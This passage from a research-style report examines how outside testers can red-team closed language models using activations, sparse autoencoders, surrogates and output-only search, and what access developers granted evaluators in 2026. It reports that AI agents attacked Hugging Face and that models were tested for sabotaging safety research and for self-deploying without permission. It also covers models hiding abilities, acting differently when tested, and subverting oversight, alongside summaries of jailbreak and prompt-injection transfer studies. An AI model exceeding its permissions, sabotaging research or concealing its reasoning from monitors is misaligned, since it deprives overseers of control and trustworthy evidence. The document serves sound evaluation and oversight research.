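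The most demanding check is to train a second dictionary independently and compare the two. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) compares the directions of features by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, and counts a feature as paired if its best match in the other dictionary scores above 0.7. It counts a feature as shared only if the encoders and the decoders give the same match and both similarities exceed 0.7. Low overlap is poor evidence of tampering, because honestly trained dictionaries can differ just as much. It is more useful to run the same prompts through both dictionaries and see whether the tester's repeatedly shows new features on a sensitive subject while the developer's shows none. The second dictionary could be small. At 8,192 entries per vector, activations for 50 million tokens take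 up about 0.8 TB, although a dictionary trained on so little data from a very large model would be crude.

Ahlers and colleagues also suggest signing files and comparing the model's behavior with and without the SAE, but they tested neither defense. A signature proves that nobody has changed the file since the developer signed it, which doesn't help a tester who doubts the developer. None of these checks has an agreed passing threshold. McDougall and colleagues write that researchers have reached no consensus on a reliable measure of an SAE's quality.

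### Searching without a dictionary

The kinds of activation-guided red-teaming that do without an SAE still need readings from the target model.

A tester can measure novelty directly on the activations, as the TensorFuzz tool and the RACC method do. Neither requires a billion tokens of preparation. But a new region of activation space has no label showing what the model has represented.

Individual neurons may be easier to interpret than researchers used to assume. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares SAEs with units already in the model's feed-forward layers, the parts that process each token separately. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) studies transcoders, relatives of SAEs that learn to imitate a feed-forward layer, and concludes that many of their features are "neurons in disguise". If these results hold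 for a closed model, a tester could count neurons instead of dictionary features and lose less than expected. The host would then have to return values from inside the feed-forward layers, which some serving tools do not expose.

Linear probes, such as the value probe described earlier, need even fewer resources. A tester trains one on labeled examples, and a thousand examples with one vector each take up 16 MB, a millionth of what the dictionary in the example needs. But a probe detects only what its examples represent. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) argues for SAEs on this ground, and this limitation is a strong reason to prefer them for failures that nobody has yet described. For a known danger, such as instructions for making a particular weapon, a probe is usually the better first choice.

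Another approach is to have a language model describe the activations in words. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models to take activations and a question, such as whether a statement is true, and answer the question. Training took 10 GPU-hours for an 8-billion-parameter model and 90 for a 70-billion-parameter one. The oracles did not need retraining to work on further-trained versions of the same models, which avoids one weakness of SAEs. But each oracle was an adapted copy of the model whose activations it read, so the developer of a closed model would have to train and run it. This happened with Claude Haiku 3.5 in a study whose authors included Anthropic staff.

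Testers cannot easily avoid this by adapting an open-weight model instead. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe another's activations. Llama named a country's currency correctly 79% of the time when reading its own activations, while Ministral, a model from a different company, never did when reading Llama's. But Llama did equally well on average across six kinds of question when it was given only the original text, without activations. A describer may therefore be repeating what is in the prompt, or relying on its own training, instead of revealing anything about the target.

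In a natural language autoencoder, one model describes an activation in words and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description. This adds a check, because a description that leaves out too much produces a large error. As with oracles, the output is text, and two differently worded descriptions may mean the same thing, so a tester would have to sort the descriptions into categories before counting new ones. The tester would also have to run a language model for every reading, whereas an SAE needs only one matrix multiplication.

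## What can be done without access to the model's internals

A tester who cannot read a closed model's activations can still use a different model (a surrogate) to search for attacks, study the closed model's texts, or use its outputs to guide the search. According to the fourth premise, none of these methods can replace access to the model's internal states. Each still provides some of what activation readings would, and searching on a surrogate comes closest to being enough in practice.

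### Searching on a surrogate

A tester can search for prompts on an open-weight surrogate and then try them on the closed model. The tester will see which prompts also work there, but not which of the closed model's failures the search missed.

The rate at which prompts found on one model also work on others varies widely between studies. In *JailBound*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used full access to one 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to search for prompts, then tried them on dozens of other models, both open and closed. They report non-trivial carry-over between models.

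Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, give figures from a public competition. Participants hid instructions in material that an AI agent reads while it works, such as emails and web pages. They worked from outputs alone, so the results concern carry-over in general and not activation-guided search. The organizers then reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model. Attacks that had worked on the open-weight Qwen3 VL succeeded 0% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5 and 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but 25% to 64% of the time on weaker models. In the other direction, the 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time elsewhere. This is bad news for surrogate search, because the surrogate will often be the less robust of the two models. (Even on the model where it first worked, an attack often failed the second time,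 so 100% is the wrong yardstick.)

In *ContextualJailbreak* (2026), by contrast, 40 prompts developed on a single open model also worked on closed frontier models at high rates. The studies may disagree partly because they count different things as failures. Dziemian and colleagues usually required the agent to take one particular harmful action and conceal it from the user, whereas *ContextualJailbreak* graded how harmful the answers were. *APort Vault* (2026), a test of AI agents that handle payments, fits this explanation. At levels 2 to 4, only 83 of 2,809 attacks obtained a forbidden transfer from any of the 14 models. Of those 83, 43 worked on one model and none on more than five. Attacks carried over between models much more readily when judged by whether the agent requested a transfer than by whether the transfer was completed.

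A search strategy may transfer between models better than individual prompts do. In *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026), a program learned on one open model which kinds of instructions to combine, then attacked another open model without further training. In the two reported comparisons, neither of which involved a closed model, it kept 86% and 98% of the success rate of a program trained on the second model.

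Different models also share some ordinary mistakes. *FailureScope* (2026) used other models' failures to predict which tasks a model would fail. Predictions based on the most similar model had an AUC of 0.88, meaning they ranked a random failed task above a random passed one 88% of the time. A majority vote of the other models had an AUC of 0.74.

### When a surrogate resembles its target

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, studied what makes attacks transfer from one model to another. They tested about 10,000 adversarial prompts on 20 open-weight models, which gave 380 ordered pairs. They measured the similarity of two models by running 10,000 harmless prompts through both and checking whether prompts with nearby activations in one also had nearby activations in the other. In the most similar pairs, a prompt's strength on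 one model was always a good predictor of its success on the other. Some dissimilar pairs also showed strong transfer. The similarity measure needs activations from both models, so a tester cannot use it to choose a surrogate for a closed model.

In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) compare models using only token probabilities. They gave eleven models yes-or-no questions about short passages and recorded the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "true" to that of "false". They deleted one sentence at a time and measured how far each deletion moved the log-odds. For each pair of models, they computed r², the share of the variation in one model's numbers that a straight-line fit to the other's explains. Between open and closed models, the median r² was 0.67 for the answers but only 0.40 for the effects of the deletions. When they deleted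 single words instead, the medians over all pairs were 0.72 for the answers and 0.17 for the effects.

Two models can agree on an answer while relying on different parts of the text, partly because both tend to know the right answer. On questions that both answered correctly, the models agreed more about the effects of deletions than about the size of the log-odds. The best surrogate for GPT-4o, a Qwen model, picked out the sentence that mattered most to GPT-4o 82% of the time when one sentence strongly supported the surrogate's answer, but only 47% of the time otherwise. Chlenski and colleagues conclude that testers should measure a surrogate's fidelity rather than assume it. They did not test SAE features, so it is unknown how closely one model's feature coverage follows another's.

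A surrogate search is most likely to miss failures unique to the target. If the developer's training data caused the closed model to behave badly after a certain phrase, no surrogate has the same flaw, so the search will not favor prompts containing that phrase.

### Reading the closed model's texts with another model's SAE

A tester can also feed the closed model's prompts and answers to an open model as plain text, then encode the open model's activations with its sparse autoencoder (SAE). In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) developed this into a general tool for analyzing text from any source. They used Llama 3.3 70B as the open model, with an SAE of 65,536 features on one layer. They recorded each feature's highest strength in a document and compared how often features appeared in different collections of documents.

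Jiang and colleagues used sparse autoencoder (SAE) features to compare models' answers to the same prompts, and found that Grok-4 clears up ambiguities more often than nine other frontier models. Having a language model look for such differences cost two to eight times as much. The features capture a text's behavior as well as its subject. When the researchers searched for a model stuck in a repetitive loop, an ordinary search by meaning returned a text about loops, while the SAE search returned one that repeated itself. A red-teamer could use this method to find strange answers among thousands, or to avoid testing the same idea repeatedly.

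The resulting coverage figure measures how varied the texts are as the reader represents them, so it depends heavily on the reader. Joshi and colleagues found that several SAEs on a model's earliest layer reached over 99% coverage, while SAEs on deeper layers stayed lower with similar numbers of prompts. The SAE may also lack the features that a red-teamer needs. Jiang and colleagues found labels for only 61,521 of their SAE's features and suggested that the rest may be missing because Goodfire, which trained it, had removed many harmful features.

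One model's features can still be informative about texts meant for another model. Li and colleagues used Llama's features to find gaps in the training data for toxicity detectors, then generated examples to fill them. These examples raised the scores of detectors built on Llama, Mistral and Qwen by about 10, 20 and 17 points. The Qwen detector gained more from examples based on Llama's features than from examples based on Qwen's own. This is good evidence that Llama's features capture differences that matter to other models, but it doesn't show that Qwen computes the same features when it processes the same text.

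A reader model's output depends only on the text it receives. If the closed model refuses two prompts in the same words, the reader's features for the two refusals are identical, even if the closed model processed the prompts differently.

### Mapping one model's activations onto another's

A more ambitious idea is to predict the closed model's activations from an open model's. Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, run the same prompt through a source model and a target model and collect the activations of its last token at every layer. Call these Xˢ and Xᵗ. They then train a map A that minimizes the average of

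‖A(Xˢ) − Xᵗ‖²

over the training prompts. For each target layer, the map first takes a weighted mix of the source layers, with weights that depend on the prompt, and then converts the mix into the target's activation space. Earlier methods usually paired each target layer with a single source layer at a similar depth.

Researchers trained maps from a source model's activations to a target model's for 42 pairs of models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using only about a thousand training conversations. On new prompts, the target activation closest to the predicted one belonged to the right prompt 81% to 85% of the time, depending on the models' relative sizes. Detecting a specific property was harder. A probe trained on the target to detect false answers had an average AUC between 0.66 and 0.69 when applied to activations mapped from the source, where guessing scores 0.5.

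Training the map requires reading the target model's activations, which appear in the formula as Xᵗ. Sudakov and colleagues state that the method therefore works only for open models or when the provider of a closed model runs it. Each pair of models also needs its own map.

A developer could in principle share activations for 1,000 prompts once and nothing afterwards. For a model with 80 layers and 8,192 two-byte entries per vector, the last-token activations for those prompts take up about 1.3 GB. The tester could then train a map from the source model's activations to the closed model's and use it to predict activations for any number of new prompts. But the predictions cannot contain distinctions absent from the source model's activations, so the method would miss whatever is unique to the closed model. Predictions for the last token alone would also miss features active only earlier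 in the prompt.

Using one model's SAE on another also requires access to the second model's activations. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, trained maps in both directions between a small and a large model of the same family. To use the small model's SAE on the large one, they map the large model's activations down, apply the SAE, and map the result back up. For a pair of Gemma 2 models, the share of variance left unexplained rose from 0.21 to 0.42. One reason is that the small model's vectors have fewer entries, so the transferred SAE covers only part of the large model's activation space. The transferred SAE is more useful as a starting point for training, where it saved 30% to 50% of the computation at high levels of accuracy. That would help a tester who already has access to activations but is short of computing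 time.

### Steering by outputs alone

An output-only search can reward variety as well as harm. According to *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026), a search that follows a single harmfulness score can keep selecting one successful family of prompts. Quality-diversity search avoids this by keeping the best prompt of each kind. It sorts prompts into a grid, for example by writing style and risk category, and keeps a new prompt if it fills an empty cell or scores higher than the prompt already there. *Diversifying Toxicity Search in Large Language Models Through Speciation* (2026) measures quality by the toxicity of the answer and diversity by the theme of the prompt. Other methods listed in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) directly reward novelty or difference from past attempts.

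Searching for prompts to fill a grid of categories is close to a coverage-guided search with cells in place of features, and it works on any model that returns text. But the tester has to choose the categories, so the grid has no cell for a kind of failure that nobody anticipated. Grouping prompts by the similarity of their texts avoids a fixed grid, but it still doesn't show how the target model represented those prompts internally.

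Token probabilities reveal more than the text alone, because two identical refusals can differ in how likely they were. Some providers don't offer them, so Chlenski and colleagues had to leave out Claude and the GPT-5 models. Raw chains of thought could also show that the model detected something that doesn't appear in its answer, but Dziemian and colleagues note that frontier providers typically hide them.

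### Two identical refusals

The locksmith prompt shows how much each substitute can recover. The tiny model computed (4, 2, 3, 1) for the original prompt. Suppose the French version adds a feature with direction (½, −½, −½, ½) and, as before, strength 0.8. The vector becomes (4.4, 1.6, 2.6, 1.4), and the model gives the same refusal to both prompts.

Suppose also that this layer is the last one, so the model chooses its first word directly from the vector. Chlenski and colleagues show that the log-odds between two tokens are then

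log P(t) − log P(s) = z · (uₜ − uₛ)

where z is the last layer's vector and uₜ and uₛ are fixed vectors belonging to the tokens. If uₜ − uₛ for "Sorry" and "Sure" is (½, ½, ½, ½), the log-odds are (4 + 2 + 3 + 1)/2 = 5 for the original and (4.4 + 1.6 + 2.6 + 1.4)/2 = 5 for the French version. The odds of a refusal are about 148 to 1 both times. The new feature is perpendicular to the direction that these two tokens measure, so it leaves no trace in their log-odds.

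Probabilities for more tokens would measure more directions. Four suitable differences would be enough to recover the tiny model's whole vector. A real vector has thousands of entries, however, and APIs return probabilities for only a handful of tokens. They also depend only on the last layer, which may have lost a feature that was active in the middle of the model. (Real models rescale the vector before this step, which can leave a faint trace even of a perpendicular change.)

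| What the tester has | When it separates the two prompts | What the difference shows |
|---|---|---|
| The refusals | Never | |
| A few token probabilities | If the feature changes the odds between those tokens | The target reacted differently |
| Raw chain of thought | If the model writes about the difference | The target probably registered it |
| A surrogate's activations, or an SAE reading the prompts | If the other model has a similar feature | Another model registered it |
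| A map trained on the target's activations | If the source model registers the difference | The target would probably register it too |
| The target's activations and a dictionary | If the dictionary contains the feature | The target registered it |

White-box access is therefore a strict precondition for measuring the target's own feature coverage, because someone has to read the target's activations and no other model's features can substitute for them. Testers can find failures without it, since every substitute except the map works without internal access and several have found failures in closed models. How many more failures testers would find with activation readings is an empirical question. The case for needing those readings is strongest where the closed model differs from every open one, because surrogates and outside readers are least useful there.

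Any tester with enough hardware has full access to open-weight models. Hardware can be an obstacle even for researchers at large companies. Chlenski and colleagues work at Meta, which developed Llama, but they lacked the computing capacity to run two 70-billion-parameter Llama models themselves, so they used an API and treated both as closed.

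## Who holds the access today, and what that does to testing

According to the fifth premise, developers control the activations and dictionaries of closed models and seldom share either. In 2026, the largest developers let outside testers see far more than before, including unreleased models, raw chains of thought and internal documents, but they still rarely share activations. Among the year's best-known arrangements, only OpenAI's pilot with Goodfire centers on the model's internals, and its results go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

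### Access before the pledges

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the company's terms for outside testers in late 2025. Testers received early versions of its models, in some cases with fewer safeguards, and several organizations could read the raw chain of thought. OpenAI had to review and approve anything they wanted to publish. Its contracts also made the outputs of unreleased models confidential, along with any work testers produced by using those models. The access OpenAI described did not include activations, but a tester who had counted the features active in an unreleased model would presumably have needed written approval to publish even the count.

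Access varied between developers, even for a government body. The UK AI Security Institute tested whether four models would sabotage safety research. It could read full chains of thought from the three Anthropic models but not from GPT-5, as Souly, Kirk and colleagues report in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026).

A few outsiders had more access. Anthropic gave Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety research group, employee-level access in 2024, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025). The same survey lists Meta, DeepSeek and Z.ai as publishing the weights of their frontier models, so nobody needed permission to read those models' activations.

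*Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) presents the broadest assessment of early 2026, carried out by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, with raw chains of thought, and a wide range of non-public information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR's summary of what it received does not mention activations. METR assessed whether AI agents inside these companies could start running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale, but that they couldn't make such a deployment highly robust. The answer depends on a company's monitoring and security as much as on the model.

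### The September pledges and what followed

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In September, Anthropic said it would place independent evaluators inside its own organization, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the same month, defines such access as covering a developer's internal systems, staff and documentation. GovAI recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter.

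Employee-like access may not include activations, since many people at an AI company never look at them. Even with company equipment and help from staff, a tester who cannot query the model's layers could not complete one round of a coverage-guided search.

Anthropic acted first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. According to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), a Chinese news report, the team's six members use company hardware and office space and have roughly the same internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Whether they can read activations therefore depends on whether that team can. Anthropic also uses SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators, and in October it was in early talks with several other organizations, including Hugging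 Face.

Google shared its internal models with METR for the spring report. It also publishes the Gemma dictionaries described earlier. An outsider can therefore run a coverage search on Gemma 3 without permission, but not on the closed Gemini models.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November. OpenAI had signed up Apollo Research, which specializes in detecting deception by AI models, along with METR, Goodfire and the nonprofit research lab Transluce. Two of the partners published their own accounts of the terms, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes OpenAI's description of the others in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

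| Tester | Models and duration | Activations | Who reads the findings | What the tester may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, with four developers | Most capable internal models, four weeks | Not listed | Each company, then the public | A report the companies could not veto, minus what each redacted about itself |
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools and systems, from October | Depends on the risk team's access | Anthropic and the public | Its own reports, with redactions in set categories |
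| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models and training checkpoints, four months | Not listed | OpenAI and the public | Two reports, with redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints from the largest reinforcement learning run | Not listed | OpenAI | Findings under OpenAI's general rules for assessors |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, six weeks from early December | Not listed | A safety committee in full, the public in part | Results on released models only, with redactions |
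| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models in training | Yes, as part of model internals | Mainly OpenAI's researchers | Findings as the work progresses |

When a developer doesn't list a form of access, it hasn't always refused it. OpenAI writes that assessors may receive model checkpoints and source code, depending on what each evaluation needs. Assessors can record activations if they can run their own code on a checkpoint, but not if they can only sample text from it. OpenAI specifies sampling for METR. Apollo will get "the tools and compute needed to conduct independent testing", which may or may not include access to activations.

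### Two pilots with different purposes

Goodfire's researchers will work inside OpenAI and use their own software to analyze model internals, mainly to monitor and debug training runs and improve alignment. The findings are primarily for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to make the models safer. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work, though he is glad OpenAI is getting the help.

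Transluce will do a more conventional audit, judging how well OpenAI's internal alignment tests capture behavior such as deception and manipulation. Its staff may read raw chains of thought, selected tests, many transcripts from earlier runs, and documents that set out OpenAI's safety arguments. They can also use some of their own tools on the models. They cannot publish results about internal-only models, but the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings.

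The team with the deepest access to the models reports mostly to the people who build them, while the team writing a public report has no stated right to activations. This arrangement makes sense if the aim is to fix the models quickly, but it is less useful to anyone who wants an independent account of what the models' internals reveal. The Goodfire pilot shows that OpenAI will let an outside company study its models' internals when the contract suits it, so the other three partners' narrower terms reflect choice rather than technical necessity.

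Transluce may be able to test how firm that choice is. It can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then publish what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions, so the public would find out if OpenAI refused a request for activations.

### Do the pilots keep the promise?

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the four assessors have very narrow access, that only two seem able to talk to OpenAI employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots, since nobody forced OpenAI to run them, but concludes that they fall short of Altman's commitment. Transluce itself writes that its access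 is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's outside assurance work, said it was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. Assessors can also ask to speak to other employees. OpenAI and Transluce plan a more complete assessment with broader access in early 2027, which slightly supports the company's case.

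The critics are right about the wording of the promise, but for activation-guided red-teaming, broad access matters less than permission to read activations. A tester who could read activations from only one layer of one model, with no Slack account, could do more of this testing than one who could read every document in the company but no activations. Conversations with staff would still help, because much of what makes the readings interpretable is informal knowledge, such as which layer works best or which activations the team left out when it trained a dictionary.

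Apollo Research had asked for that permission six months earlier in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), a collaboration with the auditing organization AVERI. The paper argues that evaluators should receive activations by default whenever a model might be hiding its abilities or recognizing that it is being tested. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than usual without mentioning the test in its chain of thought, so neither its answers nor its written reasoning would show the problem. More broadly, Apollo proposes that external evaluators get access equivalent to what the developer's own evaluators used, unless the developer can show that they don't need it. Under this rule, Goodfire's work would matter to the other three partners, because OpenAI would have to explain why a team assessing deception needs less access than a team debugging a training run.

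### The Hugging Face inquiry

In the outside inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, testers worked mostly from records. Staff from METR, one of the investigating organizations, read thousands of logs on laptops that the company supplied, IT之家 reports. METR describes this work as a brief independent investigation of the agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration.

Logs of this kind record what agents did and wrote, but normally not their activations. A host that still has the same version of the model can compute the activations later by running the logged text through it again. An investigator could then check whether, say, a feature for breaking into computers became active before the agents first wrote about doing so. Only OpenAI could have arranged this for its own models. Its leaders were interested in the approach. Altman and others spoke several times with Goodfire, which Anthropic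 backs, while staff were trying to understand the summer's security breaches, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the usual form of outside testing could not have caught the problem, because testers often received only the final version of a model, shortly before release, and this incident arose much earlier in development. An activation-guided search that started equally late would also have missed it. To cover earlier versions, testers would need activation readings from checkpoints during training. They would also need a way to check the dictionary against each checkpoint, since dictionaries can stop fitting as a model changes.

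### Disputes over publication

Anthropic's Amodei said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed that they should have "editorial independence". *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (Reuters, 2026) reports, citing two people, that both companies privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. One source said the measures under discussion included having employees watch the embedded teams at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once.

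Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced terms that were better for METR than those reports had suggested. Anthropic cannot veto publication, but it can require redactions in categories fixed in advance. These include customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*). METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

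The first result shows how much such redactions can remove. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Readers know in outline what kinds of evidence are missing, but they can't weigh that evidence themselves, which matters because much of it had several plausible interpretations.

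Activation readings would intensify the same dispute. A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that information a lab regards as crucial intellectual property can overlap with information relevant to a model's risk. The length of an activation vector and the number of layers are details of a model's architecture, which Anthropic is allowed to redact, and a report on feature coverage could hardly describe its method without including such details.

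### How control over access affects the results

A developer that supplies the dictionary also influences which failures testers search for. The locksmith prompt activated three of the tiny model's eight features, so coverage was three eighths. If the developer declares only four of the eight relevant to safety, including the three active ones, coverage rises to three quarters. If the developer then decides that the fourth isn't relevant, coverage reaches 100% without any new prompts.

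This can happen without dishonesty. People who have spent a year training a model to refuse certain requests tend to think of those same requests when they choose the features to search for. External testers are useful partly because they worry about other things, and they lose some of that advantage if they have to work from the developer's list. With raw activations, they could train a probe for a concern the developer never considered.

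Coverage figures are also hard for others to replicate. If a developer redacts the threshold, the prompts or any other detail the figure depends on, nobody can check it exactly. For internal-only models, Transluce's terms keep the results out of the public report, so outsiders would have no figure to check.

Closed access weakens evidence that a model is safe more than evidence that it is unsafe, because outsiders can confirm failures much more easily. If an activation-guided search finds a prompt that makes a released model explain how to break into a house, anyone with an account can send that prompt, at least until the developer fixes the problem, without knowing which features led the tester to it. But if a developer says that its testers covered 90% of the relevant features and found nothing serious, nobody outside can repeat the readings behind that claim.

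Testers who need a developer's permission also have reason to stay on good terms with it. METR is unusually frank about this in its *Frontier Risk Report*. It let companies leave the exercise silently before they approved the use of their information. It also set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions and avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. In some cases it left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main question. Each decision seems reasonable by itself, but readers can't tell how much these decisions changed the overall picture.

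A tester that depends on a developer for access can still criticize that developer. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the AI research and development section of Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, METR criticized the sample size and framing of a staff survey. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR much deeper access. Financial dependence is also limited, since METR takes no payment from Anthropic and Transluce takes none from OpenAI, although OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs. But neither group can replace the access if a developer withdraws it. A group that specializes in reading activations would be even more vulnerable than METR to losing access, because it could not fall back on testing the public version of a closed model.

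If few teams can do this kind of work and they are banned from working for two companies at once, a developer that hires one may leave its rivals with nobody suitable. The ban would also make it harder for one team to apply the same methods to several closed models, which would make those models harder to compare.

### The developers' side

Developers have good reasons to do much of this testing themselves. They know what text they trained the model on and which layers their researchers have studied. They can also train a dictionary on a billion tokens and examine every checkpoint from the start of training, without having to negotiate or wait for access.

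If Goodfire notices a worrying feature during a training run, OpenAI's researchers can change the run that week, whereas a public report might appear months after the model's release. Publishing too early could also give attackers a list of working prompts. OpenAI's principles for outside assessors therefore include time to fix problems before publication, as Constantin reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026). A short fixed period seems fair, but an open-ended one would let OpenAI delay publication indefinitely.

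The security risk is also real, and some of it comes from the testers. OpenAI reports that on 29 July the testing company Irregular told it about an accident during a cybersecurity exercise. Irregular had told OpenAI's models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in its test environment gave them access. In one test, the fictional target's name also matched a real domain. Incidents like this are a good argument for running sensitive tests on the developer's premises and under its security controls, but a weaker one for excluding outsiders, because the models that attacked Hugging Face were OpenAI's own.

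These are reasons not to hand over the weights, or to publish dangerous prompts before the developer has fixed the problem, but they don't count against letting external testers read activations inside the developer's systems. The strongest objection is commercial, that a competitor might learn something about the model from the readings. Anthropic and OpenAI evidently take this objection seriously, and its strength depends on how much a reading reveals.

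### Access is not evidence

A tester with permission to read everything could still learn very little. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes this point in its title. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, says that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Six weeks with a handful of models is little time to learn an unfamiliar system, let alone validate a dictionary for it. A developer could also advertise that it has outside researchers in its offices as a sign of safety before they had learned anything.

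Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a partial answer: organize the work around the developer's own safety claims and have evaluators try to verify or falsify them. One of the four claims Apollo will assess at OpenAI is that the reasoning behind any attempt to subvert oversight would be detectable. Chains of thought are enough for only half of that test, because they don't include reasoning the model never writes down.

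With access to activations, Apollo could choose in advance a set of features or probes that seem to track such reasoning. It could then run the model on tasks where subversion is possible and count the cases in which the readings were high but the chain of thought contained nothing suspicious. Many such cases would be evidence against relying on chains of thought alone, if the readings stayed low on ordinary tasks. Finding none would be reassuring only if the same features or probes had detected examples of hidden subversion that the testers planted beforehand. The testers would also have to set the threshold for a high reading before the first run, since almost any result can look acceptable at a threshold chosen afterwards.

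## Whether reading internals finds failures that outside testing misses

Researchers have compared testing with and without access to a model's internals in several ways, but most of their experiments involved an easier task than an open-ended search for unknown failures.

### How much one layer is worth

Sarah Cen and Rohan Alur argued that auditors should decide what to test before they ask for access. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) later measured how much access different tests need. They varied three resources together: how much of the model's internals the auditor can read, how many queries the auditor can make, and how large a network the auditor can train to analyze the results. For each combination, they trained a probe, here a small neural network, and measured how well it performed the audit.

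Lie detection, the audit closest to red-teaming, was tested on four open-weight models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. A system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, tells the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive, and a user then asks whether a statement is true. A reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise gets right. With the least access, the probe receives only the question and the reply, not the system prompt. The next level adds a summary of the reply's token probabilities. Further levels add activations layer by layer, starting near the output and working back.

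Goyal and colleagues score the probes by AUROC, the same measure as the AUC given earlier for *FailureScope*. Here it is the chance that a random lie gets a higher score than a random honest reply. Suppose three lies score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two honest replies score 0.5 and 0.2. The lie scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a lie and an honest reply, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. The share of lies a probe catches depends on where the tester sets the threshold, so an AUROC of 0.92 doesn't mean that the probe catches 92% of lies.

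The first layer that the probe could read raised the AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each layer after that added 0.01 or less.

| What the probe can read | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No activations | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Activations of one layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

A tester with 100 transcripts and activations from one layer therefore did slightly better than one with thirty times as many transcripts and no activations. A probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. If these results hold for closed models, a host could provide nearly all the benefit by returning activations from a single layer.

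The averages combine models with very different results. The AUROC from the reply text alone ranged from 0.78 for Mistral to 0.91 for Gemma, so full access added 0.21 for Mistral but only 0.08 for Gemma. Mistral was also the only model for which extra transcripts could make up for missing activations.

The comparison probably favors activations too much. The text-only probe works from a compressed count of the words in the question and the reply, and has no knowledge of the world. If the model agrees that Madrid is in Italy, anyone who knows some geography, or another language model, can spot the falsehood without reading activations. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that their scores are lower bounds, since a better method might achieve more with the same resources. The text-only score probably has the most room to improve.

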